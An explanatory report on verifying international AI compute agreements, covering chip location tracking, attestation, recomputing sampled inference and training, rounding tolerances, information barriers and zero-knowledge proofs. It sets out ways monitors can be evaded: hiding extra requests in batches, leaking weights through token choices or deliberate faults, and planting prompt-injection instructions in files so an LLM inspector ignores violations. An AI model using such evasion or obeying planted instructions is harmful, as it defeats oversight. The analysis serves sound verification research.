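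The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would turn the idea into some kind of obligation, but accounts differ on what the bill requires. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the version it approved did not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and it accepted existing business practices as security mechanisms. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays a statement from the House committee on China that the bill requires the Commerce Department to implement location verification. Both accounts may be right if the department has to verify where chips are but companies can choose how to show it.

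The Senate then put the act into its version of the annual defence bill, The Korea Times reported in November (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On December 3, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final package. Eastland cites people familiar with the talks who say the text has changed very little (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress still had to pass the package. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) describes the bills under discussion as requiring location trackers on some chips, so the disagreement about their content has persisted.

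According to PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025), Nvidia argues that users can turn optional software on or off and the company can repair it, whereas a flaw in a fixed hardware control stays in every chip. The company cites the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in government access, as an example. The argument is sound for an ordinary customer, but a treaty verifier could use optional software only if the operator agreed to leave it running and the verifier could tell when it had been turned off.

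The American law would also be one-sided, because it would help the United States find exported chips but give China no information about chips in American data centres. The Chinese regulator cited American calls for tracking when it questioned Nvidia, so a tracking requirement that one side imposes may make a mutual one harder to agree on later.

### Whether rivals can trust the same chip

Researchers disagree about whether an agreement between rivals could ever rely mainly on attestation. Baker and colleagues think that on-chip features could ultimately leave the smallest margins of error of any method, because they have direct access to the code and data, while every other technical method works from outside. Even on a single chip, a trusted power meter leaves room for a great deal of hidden work, whereas a trustworthy counter would leave almost no doubt about the total amount of work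 done.

They don't claim that such a counter exists. They expect operators to be able to get around on-chip checks until research has made substantial progress, and they note that chipmakers rarely invite leading outside experts to attack their products. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's features of this kind. Errors in the hardware itself usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

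The proposed remedy is to inspect the chips physically. Both sides would agree on a design, preferably one that puts all the security functions in a small, separate module. They would then pick chips at random, strip them layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the images with the design. If 1% of the chips were doctored, the usual sample of about 300 would very probably include one. At $30,000 per chip, destroying the sample would cost $9 million, which is affordable for a cluster of 20,000 chips worth $600 million. The verifier could also cancel the chipmaker's authority to approve firmware and take over that role.

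But the calculation assumes that the microscope can show the difference. Cankaya points to an experiment in which researchers built a hidden function into a chip by changing only its dopants, the traces of other elements that control how silicon conducts electricity. The circuit layout stayed the same, and the alteration was nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues cite other work suggesting that careful examination of selected layers may reveal some hidden circuits of this general type. The question is therefore still open, but whoever wants both states to rely on the chip bears the burden of proof.

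Cankaya also draws evidence from nuclear arms control, where inspectors wanted electronic instruments that could confirm facts about a warhead without revealing its design. Both the inspectors and the hosts had to trust these instruments. By Cankaya's account, researchers have worked on such systems for three decades and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips built for a single task. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". An AI chip is far more complex than those instruments, and its maker also wants maximum speed, which often conflicts with security. Cankaya therefore advises the field to give mutually trusted AI chips very low priority and to have each side check the other's results on machines it trusts.

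Nobody has found a method in nuclear verification, but that doesn't prove that none can exist. Gloria Z is more hopeful because AI companies now have a commercial reason to make protected hardware easier to audit. Commercial products already use open designs for small security chips, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. But an open design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, and these chips do far less than an AI processor. Commercial customers also don't need protection against a state that can pressure the chipmaker, so commercial demand probably won't produce hardware that meets a treaty's requirements.

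The two positions are closer than they appear because they concern different timescales. Baker and colleagues describe what on-chip checks might achieve after years of work and perhaps the replacement of millions of chips, while Cankaya wants a system that governments could install on existing hardware within weeks or months. Cankaya has the better case on the shorter timescale. Attestation could still be useful as additional evidence in an early agreement, since a cheating operator would have to forge signatures that agreed with the power readings and the fingerprinted traffic. It could also support audits of companies, where the auditor and the company may both be willing to trust the chipmaker.

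## Recomputing samples of the declared work

A verifier who doesn't trust reports from the operator's chips can have a sample of the declared work run again. If the operator says that a model gave a certain answer to a request, running the same model on that request should produce the same answer. Recomputation tests the content of a record, whereas a power reading shows only that a chip was busy. But it requires the model's weights, which are the operator's most valuable secrets.

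### From record to rerun

Suppose an operator answers 10 million requests in a day.

1. As each answer leaves, the operator commits to a record of the request, the answer and the settings. The settings include the model version and the random seed, a number that determines how the software chooses among the likely next tokens.
2. At the end of the day, the verifier draws 3,000 records at random.
3. The operator delivers the plaintext of those records, the weights and the software to the machine that will do the rerun. The machine hashes them and compares the results with the commitments.
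4. The machine feeds the request and the recorded answer into the model together and works out which token the model would have chosen at each position. It can process all positions in parallel because the answer already exists. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, say that this is typically three to ten times faster than writing the answer token by token.
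5. The machine compares its tokens with the recorded ones.

For training, the operator regularly saves a checkpoint of the weights and the optimiser state (running averages that steer the next adjustments), and commits to each checkpoint and to the order of the training data. The verifier picks a pair of neighbouring checkpoints. The machine loads the earlier one, trains on the recorded data and checks whether it arrives at the later one.

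A passing result is strong evidence because each output depends on billions of multiplications with the actual weights. An operator who wants a false record to pass must supply the output the declared model would have given, and the only known way to get it reliably is to run that model. Forging the record therefore frees no chip time for other work.

### Three thousand requests and one model

If all 3,000 records pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the day's records are false, provided the comparison catches every false record it examines. Just under 10,000 false records could still have gone unnoticed.

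The sample exposes 0.03% of the customer records. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) uses published figures in which a request and its answer together average 6,000 tokens, so the machine would process about 18 million tokens of customers' text. If the verifier draws a new sample every day, a customer who sends 1,000 requests a year has about a one in four chance of having at least one rerun.

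A smaller sample would protect more customers but not the model, because rerunning a single request from start to finish takes the same terabyte of weights as rerunning 3,000.

Rerunning a short training segment requires one checkpoint and a small part of the training data. The 145-day run in the training example contains 20,880 ten-minute segments, each using about 0.005% of the data. To have a 95% chance of catching an operator that falsified 1% of the segments, the verifier would rerun about 300 of them, which would expose 1.4% of the data. An early checkpoint is worth much less than the finished model, but a random sample will also include late checkpoints that are nearly as good as the finished model. Rerunning training segments also reveals the recipe, such as how the operator mixes its data and adjusts the learning rate, whereas rerunning a customer's request does not.

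Rerunning training also takes far more compute. The 300 segments would take about a million chip-hours, or six weeks on 1,000 chips. Shorter segments would take less compute to rerun, but the operator would have to save checkpoints more often.

### Why honest reruns disagree

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip performs billions of such sums for each token. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model received the same request 1,000 times, with its random choices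 switched off, and produced 80 different answers.

The order depends partly on the chip, because each generation adds its products in a different pattern. It also depends on the software, which divides the sums according to the batch size (the number of requests the chip handles at once). Batch size changes from moment to moment with customer demand. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports that, in models that turn text into lists of numbers for search, batch size changed individual numbers by about 0.0000001 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.0001 in 16-bit arithmetic. In one 8-bit version, the other inputs in the batch shifted the results by up to 0.03.

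### What a tolerance can hide

The usual response is to accept small differences. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, first removes the intended randomness by having both sides use the same seed. More than 98% of tokens then match. Where tokens differ, the method measures how much higher the verifier's copy of the model rated a different token, and averages these scores over many tokens.

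Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with up to 30 billion weights. One change they tried to detect was quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits. An operator that declares a full-precision model but secretly runs a 4-bit version needs less memory and could use the spare capacity for hidden work. Token-DiFR distinguished the two almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. When the honest examples came from two generations of chip, the basic score could no longer reliably detect the smallest changes in one of the models. A score that gave more weight to rare, large differences still could.

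A second method, Activation-DiFR, needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit version. The operator saves a compressed copy of the model's internal numbers, and the verifier compares it with one it computes itself. This checks the model's calculations but not how the software chose the words, so an operator could write any text, run the declared model over it and save numbers that match.

An operator can smuggle out data through the choice of words in a model's output. Rinberg and colleagues designed their check for cases where an attacker has taken over a company's own server. An isolated machine reruns a random part of the traffic and estimates how likely each recorded token would be if rounding were the only source of variation. In their experiments, only about 2% of tokens left any real choice. On a model with 30 billion weights, the check cut the information an attacker could hide to less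 than 0.5%, so stealing a terabyte would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The 200-day estimate is based on the company sending out about a terabyte of text a day. A free choice among 150,000 tokens carries about 17 bits, and 0.5% of that is a little under 0.1 bits per token. In the earlier calculation for network taps, a leak rate close to this let an operator with 200,000 chips send out a terabyte in under three days. A tolerance that protects a small service may therefore not protect a large one.

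The false alarm rate is also unclear, because the paper's abstract gives it as 0.01 and the main text as 0.01%. If these are shares of honest tokens, a sample of 18 million would produce 180,000 false alarms at the higher rate and 1,800 at the lower one. Either way, the verifier would have to look for patterns across many tokens before accusing anyone.

A tolerance for rounding differences can also hide extra work inside a batch. A chip generating answers spends much of its time loading weights from memory, so adding a few requests to the batch may barely slow it down. If the operator declares a batch of eight requests but runs twelve, a third of the requests are covert. The main trace they leave in the declared answers is a slightly different pattern of rounding, which the tolerance ignores.

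### Reruns that match to the last bit

Cankaya argues that most of this variation isn't random. On Nvidia chips, repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when the chip model, software, number format, batch size and division of work among chips stayed the same. A few programs for models stored as integers were exceptions, because they add partial results in whatever order they arrive. If the operator records these settings, the verifier can demand an exact match.

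| Method | What the operator records | What the verifier compares | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | Model, number format, sampling settings and seed | A score averaged over many tokens | Small changes, especially if the chips differ |
| Rinberg and colleagues | Request, answer, seed, model release and code version | The likelihood of each token | A slow leak through the choice of words |
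| Cankaya | Chip model, exact weights, division among chips, software versions and the batch size at each step, besides the sampling settings | Every bit | Extra requests that don't change the rounding |

An exact match also makes commitments simpler. A hash can't show that two numbers are nearly equal, so a verifier who tolerates differences needs the numbers themselves. If reruns match exactly, the operator can commit to the hash of a single array from the model's last layer, because almost any change earlier in the calculation will alter that hash.

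The verifier doesn't need the same chips either. Cankaya wrote software that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chips on ordinary processors. In tests on parts of a model with 4 billion weights, the software reproduced up to 71 million intermediate numbers without an error. Its main failure was on the H100, where it mispredicted 38% of the numbers in one step of a 100-token text because Nvidia's library had switched to an undocumented method.

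For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, rerunning 3,200 requests a day would take about three server processors, or 275 if the sample were ten times larger and the texts much longer. Cankaya would multiply both figures by at least ten to allow for imitating the chip, which raises them to at least roughly 30 and 2,750 processors.

Recomputing on a different generation of chip, without imitating the original, loses much of the evidence. When Cankaya replayed work from one generation on another, a different number format stood out at more than 20 times the background noise, but a different batch size could not be distinguished from the noise. Even an exact rerun can miss extra requests, because neighbouring batch sizes sometimes produce the same rounding, and with texts longer than about 4,000 tokens the batch size stopped affecting how the model processed the prompt.

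Exact reruns require more disclosure than approximate ones. The operator must disclose batch sizes, which show how busy the service is, as well as the division of work among chips and any custom software, which are trade secrets that make a model cheaper to run. An operator can avoid recording batch sizes by using software whose rounding does not depend on batch size, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek does, but then extra requests leave no trace in the answers. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose rounding does depend on it.

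### Rerunning parts of a training run

Proof-of-learning, a 2021 scheme for checking training by recomputation, has the developer save checkpoints and a list of the data used at each step, so that a verifier can repeat selected steps and measure how far the resulting weights are from the recorded ones. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) adapts the idea to agreements between states. Software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and the operator would have to show inspectors a training record that leads to those weights. The snapshots tie the record to a particular chip, which proof-of-learning doesn't do, but they depend on the kind of trusted hardware that a rival may be able to break.

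Newer systems are designed to reduce the overhead of recomputation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model they aren't allowed to see. AFTUNE divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. The company saves the numbers that pass between blocks, along with weights and optimiser states at intervals, and sends the customer hashes of these records. The customer later picks some blocks, and a trusted execution environment in the company's data centre reruns them. Since a block contains only some of the layers, the protected memory never has to hold the whole model.

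With blocks of four layers and eight steps, AFTUNE lengthened training by 21% for a model with 8 billion weights, and checking one block took 48 seconds. AFTUNE stored 146 gigabytes for 2,048 training examples, or about 71 megabytes each. At that rate, a run that used billions of examples would need hundreds of petabytes. Larger models need more storage per example, and one with 14 billion weights took 206 gigabytes for the same number of examples.

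The chance of detection depends heavily on the type of cheating. For the training rule, the most relevant type is skipping declared steps to free chips for something else. In Jin and colleagues' calculations, checking 5% of the blocks has an 87% chance of catching an operator that skips a quarter of the steps. If the operator instead alters a tenth of the weights at a single step, checking half the blocks has only a 50% chance of catching it.

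Rounding causes less trouble in AFTUNE's training checks than in its inference checks. Tampering with a model's weights changed its behaviour only when the alterations were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors. But during inference, changes small enough to pass as 16-bit rounding could alter the model's output. Jin and colleagues therefore want inference checks to use at least 32-bit arithmetic, which would be a heavy demand on an operator that runs its models in 16 bits or fewer to save time and memory.

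*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) stores much less, saving the trainable weights and any necessary optimiser state only at the end of each interval. A committee reruns a random selection of intervals. It compares gradients (the adjustments that training would make next) rather than weights, because differences between weights can shrink when the software limits the size of each update. The researchers ran the same training on ten types of graphics processor to measure how much gradients from honest runs can differ, then set the alarm threshold at three times the largest differences they saw.

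With intervals of 2,000 steps, OVIG needed 1,996 times less storage and data transfer than with a record at every step, and the procedure added 14.3% to the computation. It caught every attack the researchers tried, including one designed to stay below the threshold while changing the model's behaviour. Proof-of-learning missed some of those attacks even with a record at every step. When Su and colleagues reused a threshold for different data or chips, OVIG wrongly rejected 0.055% of honest intervals on average and 1.1% in the worst case. At the worst-case rate, a sample of 300 intervals would produce about three false alarms.

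OVIG covers only deviations that visibly change the gradients, and it excludes attacks on the optimiser state. Both systems have been tested only on models of at most 14 billion weights, in much smaller jobs than the training rule covers. Exact reruns would remove the need for a threshold, but Cankaya tested them only on inference. Some training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order, which can make reruns differ, although leading developers already prefer alternatives that don't.

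### What to keep, and for how long

For inference, the operator has to keep the conversations, the seeds, and every released version of the weights and software. If a version is missing, none of the requests answered with that version can be checked. The verifier needs the original type of chip or a program that imitates it.

The operator doesn't have to keep the conversations themselves for long. Each week, the verifier could draw its sample from the previous week's commitments, and the operator could delete everything else after the draw. This would suit services that promise quick deletion better than a year-long archive would, but the verifier couldn't re-examine the deleted conversations later.

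A training run needs longer storage. For a model with a trillion weights, saving a checkpoint every ten minutes for 145 days, at ten bytes per weight, would fill about 209 petabytes. The disks would cost about €3.7 million at the price per petabyte estimated for the archive of network traffic. This is small compared with the cost of 20,000 chips, but the archive would contain thousands of copies of a valuable model.

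Jin and colleagues prefer to start checking after training has finished, because the operator may learn from early checks which blocks the customer tends to choose. Under the training rule, waiting until then would be too late to stop a forbidden run. The verifier can check during the run if it draws segments uniformly at random each time, because the operator then can't use earlier draws to predict later ones.

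### Where to do the rerun

| Host | What leaves the operator's site | Who could most easily rig the result |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Only the verdict, if the machine is properly isolated | The operator, by making false records pass |
| Third party | Weights and sampled records | The third party, or a state that bribes, pressures or hacks it |
| Verifier | Weights and sampled records, which go straight to a rival | The verifier, by reporting a mismatch that never occurred |

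Recomputing the work at its own site gives the verifier the most confidence, but the operator would have to give its weights to the party most likely to steal them. If the weights are already public, anyone can rerun the model, and only the customer records and the operator's settings remain at risk.

One possible compromise is to have a third party recompute the work. In OVIG, each committee member repeats the work independently and the majority decides, so one dishonest member can't settle the result. But every member needs the model and the data, and Su and colleagues offer no privacy for data in a dispute. A committee of three neutral institutes would be harder to corrupt than a single institute, but thieves could steal the weights from any of the three.

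If the recomputation is done at the operator's site, the weights can stay in the building. AFTUNE works this way, but it relies on a protected processor that a state might be able to break. A false pass is also harder to expose than a false accusation, because an accused operator will demand a second rerun, while nobody has a reason to question a pass.

Cankaya's software offers a better version of this option for inference. The verifier could bring ordinary processors that it trusts. At the lower estimate it would need about 30, few enough for both sides to inspect and guard. Neither side would have to trust an AI chip from the other's supplier. The operator would still need assurance that the verifier's machines release only the verdict, which an isolated auditing environment is meant to provide. This is the most promising of the three locations when a model is too valuable to share, though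 recomputing a training segment would need a far larger installation.

### What a rerun misses

A rerun can test only work that the operator has declared. If a cluster runs a secret training job at night, every declared job can still pass. The verifier needs power readings, network taps or a complete account of chip-hours to detect the undeclared run.

An operator can also hide chip use while submitting genuine records. It could save the records of a finished training run, declare them again a year later and use the chips for something else, and every segment would still match when rerun. To prevent this, the verifier could require the operator to set the initial weights using a fresh random number supplied at the start of each run, and demand commitments during the run. The operator might instead overstate the chips a job needed, claiming 20,000 when 15,000 would have been enough. Rerunning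 part of the job on the same type of chip shows how long it should take. Measuring that chip's power use during the rerun also lets the verifier calculate a tighter limit on hidden work from the operator's power use.

A developer can also truthfully declare work that is forbidden. If a model was trained on prohibited biological data, a rerun will confirm that it came from that data, but a person or a program still has to recognise the data as prohibited. Software could check the sampled records for this while they are in the machine, but sampling is poorly suited to finding rare misuse. If 100 of the day's 10 million requests helped to plan a cyberattack, a sample of 3,000 would have only a 3% chance of including any of them.

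## Limiting what leaves the site: information barriers and zero-knowledge proofs

Any machine that reruns declared work has to read the operator's weights and customer records, so the operator needs to be sure that it outputs only the verdict. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem when confirming that a sealed container holds a real warhead, because the radiation that would prove it also reveals the warhead's design. The usual solution is an information barrier, a closed device that takes the full measurement and shows the inspector only a green or a red light.

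### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Cankaya describes two such devices. CIVET runs software that the two sides developed jointly, on hardware simple enough for both to inspect, and shows the inspector only whether the item passed. TRIS uses custom circuits that perform a single operation on a compressed version of the radiation spectrum.

With both devices, the host has to know that nothing but the colour of the light gets out, and the inspector has to know that the host hasn't rigged the light to turn green. The inspector will doubt the light if the host builds the device, but if the inspector builds it, the host will suspect a hidden recorder and won't let the device leave once it has measured a warhead. The two sides can make several copies and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart, but as with AI chips, taking a copy apart may not reveal a hidden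 function.

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to verify a warhead without ever recording its secret design. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead into a grid of detectors. Beforehand, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead always brings it to the same total. If 300 neutrons would get through at one spot and the agreed total is 1,000, the host loads 700. A genuine warhead then produces a count of about 1,000 in every detector, which reveals nothing about the design. If the host has replaced some of the material, the counts are uneven.

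A dishonest host could load the detectors with starting counts that make a fake warhead look genuine. To catch this, the inspector asks for two sets of detectors and randomly chooses which to use on the inspected item and which to use on a reference warhead known to be genuine. A set prepared for the fake has a 50% chance of being used on the reference warhead, where it will produce the wrong image. After five rounds, a cheating host has a 1 in 32 chance of going undetected.

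The method needs a reference object, which a training run lacks because two honest runs produce different models. Designers of AI checks therefore use either closed machines that read everything and release very little, or zero-knowledge proofs.

### Three clusters and one verdict

Cankaya's auditing environment doesn't depend on a box that both sides trust. It contains at least three small clusters, one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts, built from different hardware and software. They stand inside the operator's data centre without any outside connection except the monitored links, and may fill as few as three racks. A check works like this:

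1. The verifier sends in the fingerprints of the records it wants to test. The optical link has a laser only at the verifier's end and a light sensor only at the other, and the operator monitors it for light travelling backwards.
2. The operator supplies the matching plaintext and everything needed to rerun the work. Splitters copy both sides' inputs to all three clusters.
3. Each cluster hashes the plaintext, compares the result with the commitments and reassembles the packets into files.
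4. Each cluster reruns the work. A small, simple controller gives a fast processor the inputs but withholds the answer that the operator recorded, so a hacked processor can't just return the expected answer.
5. Each cluster screens the work against the rules, for example by checking whether the model is on a list of permitted models.
6. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they disagree, nothing leaves.
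7. An agreed verdict passes through a relay like the one used with network taps, and a splitter shows both sides the same bits. If the records are in order, the output may be only the fingerprints that were checked. If they aren't, it may point to the fingerprints of the suspicious ones.

The operator could obtain a false pass only by also corrupting the verifier's cluster, and the verifier could smuggle out a secret in the verdict only by making the operator's cluster produce the same altered output. This protection fails if all the clusters have the same weakness, so Cankaya wants them to share as little code and design as possible.

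The auditing environment needs much stricter physical shielding than the server hall. A leak of a few kilobits a second may be tolerable there, but the auditing environment contains the verifier's machines, which work directly on the weights, so even a few bits could matter. It is easier to guard than a whole data centre because it occupies only three racks.

TrustGuard offers some precedent for checking a machine's output before it leaves. It puts a small "sentry" beside an untrusted processor, and the sentry repeats the processor's arithmetic before releasing a result. The prototype needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough for engineers to attempt a formal proof of correctness. But TrustGuard depends on everyone trusting the sentry, and nobody has built the version with three rival clusters. Cankaya leaves secure installation and power supply unresolved, as with the taps, and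 does not settle whether each data centre needs its own environment. Sharing one would leave fewer places to guard, but the operator would have to send its secrets there, at least in encrypted form.

### Faults as messages

A cluster, like a rigged network tap, can leak a bit through a deliberate fault. The verifier could program its cluster to reject a correct result whenever a chosen bit of the weights is 1. A missing verdict would then reveal that bit. Cankaya therefore wants to limit how many faults are tolerated here too.

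The position of a fault also carries information, so the budget has to account for it. If the environment reports 3,000 checks a day one by one and at most one fails, there are 3,001 possible patterns, which can carry log₂ 3,001, or about 11.6 bits. If one check in a thousand fails by accident, a budget of three faults a day would be exceeded by chance about one day in three, and a budget of eight about once in 260 days. But a budget of eight would let the reports carry up to 77 bits a day, or about 3.5 kilobytes a year.

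The clusters could instead keep the count secret and report once a day, at a fixed time, whether the faults stayed within the budget. This would limit the message to one bit a day, but the verifier would not learn which checks had failed until there was an investigation.

### How small answers add up

Ordinary answers also leak information. If a verifier asks 10,000 questions, each with four possible answers, each answer carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so together they carry at most 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes. A terabyte of weights is 400 million times larger. But 20 bits can state a chip count of up to a million, 29 bits can locate a site anywhere on Earth to within about a square kilometre, and nine bits can give the day of the year on which the next model will be ready. These three facts take 58 bits, so the 10,000 answers could carry more than 300 such sets.

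Predictable answers carry much less than this upper limit. If an honest operator's records are reported as "consistent" 999 times out of 1,000, each answer carries about 0.01 bits on average. The operator therefore has good reason to insist on a fixed list of questions whose answers are nearly always the same, and to refuse questions that the verifier makes up as it goes along.

A limit in bits also says little about what a rival can infer when it combines the answers with other evidence. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that a series of aggregate reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival can compare the reports with power use, satellite images and hiring, and store them for analysis with better software later. To measure this kind of leakage, researchers can compare how well an observer guesses a secret before and after seeing the output:

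L = log₂(P_after / P_before)

P_before and P_after are the observer's chances of guessing correctly. If a rival has a one in 12 chance of guessing the month a model will be finished, and a year of verdicts raises this to one in three, the verdicts have leaked two bits about the date. The result depends on what the rival already knew, so an operator can't calculate it from the verdicts alone.

Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but does not think it shows that a whole verification regime could withstand a hostile state. Testing can show that a leak exists, but a failed attack does little to prove that there is none. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) draws this distinction for language models. One prompt that extracts a secret is enough to demonstrate a leak, but a certificate that leakage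 is bounded has to cover every prompt in an agreed range.

Daley wants a property called filterability, meaning that evidence of compliance can be separated from the operator's other secrets and that the operator can check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does part of this. It lets data leave a protected processor only after recording the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the data's owner can read. The system added about 0.5% to the time an AI agent needed for its tasks. In one demonstration, a malicious web page tricked an agent into sending out a user's secret, and the log revealed the theft but didn't prevent it. The design relies on protected processors and doesn't address leaks through timing. It also assumes that the company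 running the service won't use secret codes, for fear of later scrutiny, which is a weak safeguard against a spy.

### A language model that may only say yes or no

Some questions, such as whether a training program does what its documentation claims, can't be answered by calculation alone and require reading the files. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) assigns the reading to a language model inside a protected processor. The operator first commits to a hash of every file. The model can then list, search and read the files, while the verifier sends it questions from outside. A filter lets through only four answers: true, false, unsure and error. The model's reasoning goes into a log that only the operator can decrypt.

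A session is limited to about 40 questions, or 80 bits. Rowstron argues that this makes it infeasible to extract a 256-bit encryption key, but the limit applies only to a single session. A verifier that got a true-or-false answer about one bit of the key with each question would have the whole key after seven sessions. A treaty would therefore need a limit for the whole life of the agreement, or at least for each secret.

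Rowstron tested the system on 21 computer science papers with published code. A second AI system on the verifier's side broke each broad question into narrower ones. With the right paper, the verdict in 18 cases was that the code fully implemented it. Rowstron checked the other three and found the criticism justified. With a randomly chosen wrong paper, the answer was no in all 21 cases. Audits took 20 to 85 minutes.

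The system was less consistent on matters of judgement, such as whether the code seemed complete and tested. Those questions concerned only the code, so the answers should have stayed the same when the paper changed, but 18 of the 63 (29%) changed. (Rowstron's figure of less than 20% is correct only as a share of all 105 answers.) A coding tool with full access to the files disagreed with 11 of the 105 original verdicts. In one case, the confined inspector had judged a program complete although its source files were empty. In another, the inspector had reported insecure cryptography that the tool couldn't find. The tool is a weak control because it and the inspector used the same underlying model.

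Rowstron's computer had no protected processor, so the experiment only imitated one. Because models small enough to run locally were less capable, the experiment also sent the files to an outside company's model, which a state could hardly accept for its secrets.

The operator can also plant instructions in its files that tell the inspector to ignore a violation (prompt injection). Rowstron concedes that the system can't keep such instructions out, and relies on the signed record to expose the attempt later. That may deter a company that a court can force to open the record, but between rival states the operator would refuse to decrypt it. Cankaya would run inspectors like this one inside the auditing environment, where the verifier can retest the committed files with better software.

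Operators may want their own AI agents to decide what to reveal, but *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) suggests caution. All ten models in the study disclosed less when a check of the protected hardware failed, but a written claim alone that the setting was confidential made models disclose more.

### Proofs that hide the data

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier's machines never have to read the records at all. The two sides agree on a public program C. The operator then proves that it knows hidden data w for which

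C(x, w) = y

where x is a public input and y a public result. In an audit, w could be the weights, the customer's request and the answer, while x is their fingerprints. The program hashes the hidden data, reruns the model and reports whether everything matches. A true statement passes, a false one has only a negligible chance of passing, and the verifier learns nothing about w beyond what x and y already imply.

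It may seem strange that anyone can check a calculation without repeating it, but a simple shortcut shows how this is possible. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the operator claims that A × B = D, and each table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Repeating the calculation takes a trillion multiplications. Instead, the verifier picks a random column r of 10,000 numbers, after the operator has committed to the tables, and tests whether

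A × (B × r) = D × r

This takes only 300 million multiplications, and the test will almost certainly fail if D contains an error. Many proof systems use more elaborate versions of this idea and add random numbers to hide the tables. Other steps are harder to convert, and *NanoZK* (2026) gives the example of softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities.

The program is public, and standard systems build the model's architecture into it, including the number of layers and attention heads. A proof would therefore reveal to a rival state architectural details that Anthropic withholds even from METR's embedded evaluators. Cankaya mentions one system that hides the architecture and reveals only the model's approximate size, but it works for image-recognition networks, not language models.

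### What a proof costs

The first systems were slow. According to Cankaya, ZKML needed about an hour on 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory for a model with 81 million weights. In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. The pass itself would take about 0.17 seconds at the chip's top speed, so the proof took nearly 5,000 times as long.

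Later work includes *ZKTorch* (2025), on combining many proofs in parallel, and *NanoZK*, which proves a model's computation one layer at a time. NanoZK needs no secret set-up by a trusted party, but someone with a future quantum computer might be able to forge its proofs. In June 2026, Cankaya still based estimates on the 803-second figure, and cited a survey's forecast that specialised hardware will make proving 10 to 100 times faster.

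Random sampling makes even the 2024 speed useful. Cankaya assumes a fleet of 200,000 chips, with some dedicated to proving randomly chosen requests. The table shows the largest share of records that could be false, at 95% confidence, if a day passes without a failed proof.

| Chips used for proofs | Share of the fleet | Model with 13 billion weights | Model 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.28% | 2.7% |
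| 100 | 0.05% | 0.028% | 0.28% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.0028% | 0.028% |

The last column assumes that a model 100 times larger takes only ten times as long to prove, in line with the trend zkLLM showed on much smaller models. If that holds, an operator could use 0.05% of its chips to give fairly strong evidence about inference without any customer's text leaving the operator's machines.

Training is much harder to prove. Rerunning 300 ten-minute segments of the run in the training example took about a million chip-hours. If proving them took even 1,000 times as long, it would need a billion chip-hours, more than 14 times as many as the forbidden run used. The verifier would have to choose far smaller pieces. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a more efficient proof of training for language models, but its code will become public only after peer review.

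Zero-knowledge proofs also calculate with whole numbers, so they don't reproduce a chip's rounding. The difference hardly affects the quality of the output, but it leaves as much room for extra requests in a batch as an approximate rerun does. Reproducing the exact rounding inside a proof is an unsolved problem. For now, Cankaya sensibly treats the auditing environment as plan A and zero-knowledge proofs as plan B.

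### Checks that need an outside opinion

Even if zero-knowledge proofs took less computation, they would not be enough for every rule. If an agreement bans training on dangerous biological data, the check may require an expert's opinion or a laboratory test. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) call such an outside source an oracle and prove that no method can provide zero knowledge for all checks that consult one, even if the verifier may take much longer than the original calculation.

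Their example of a drug company shows why. The company wants to convince a partner that a secret molecule has passed every laboratory test. It can report the results, but a dishonest company could invent results that look the same. The partner can tell the difference only by asking the laboratory about the molecule, which requires knowing what the molecule is. The formal proof, which replaces the laboratory with a source of random answers, shows only that some checks of this type can't be zero knowledge.

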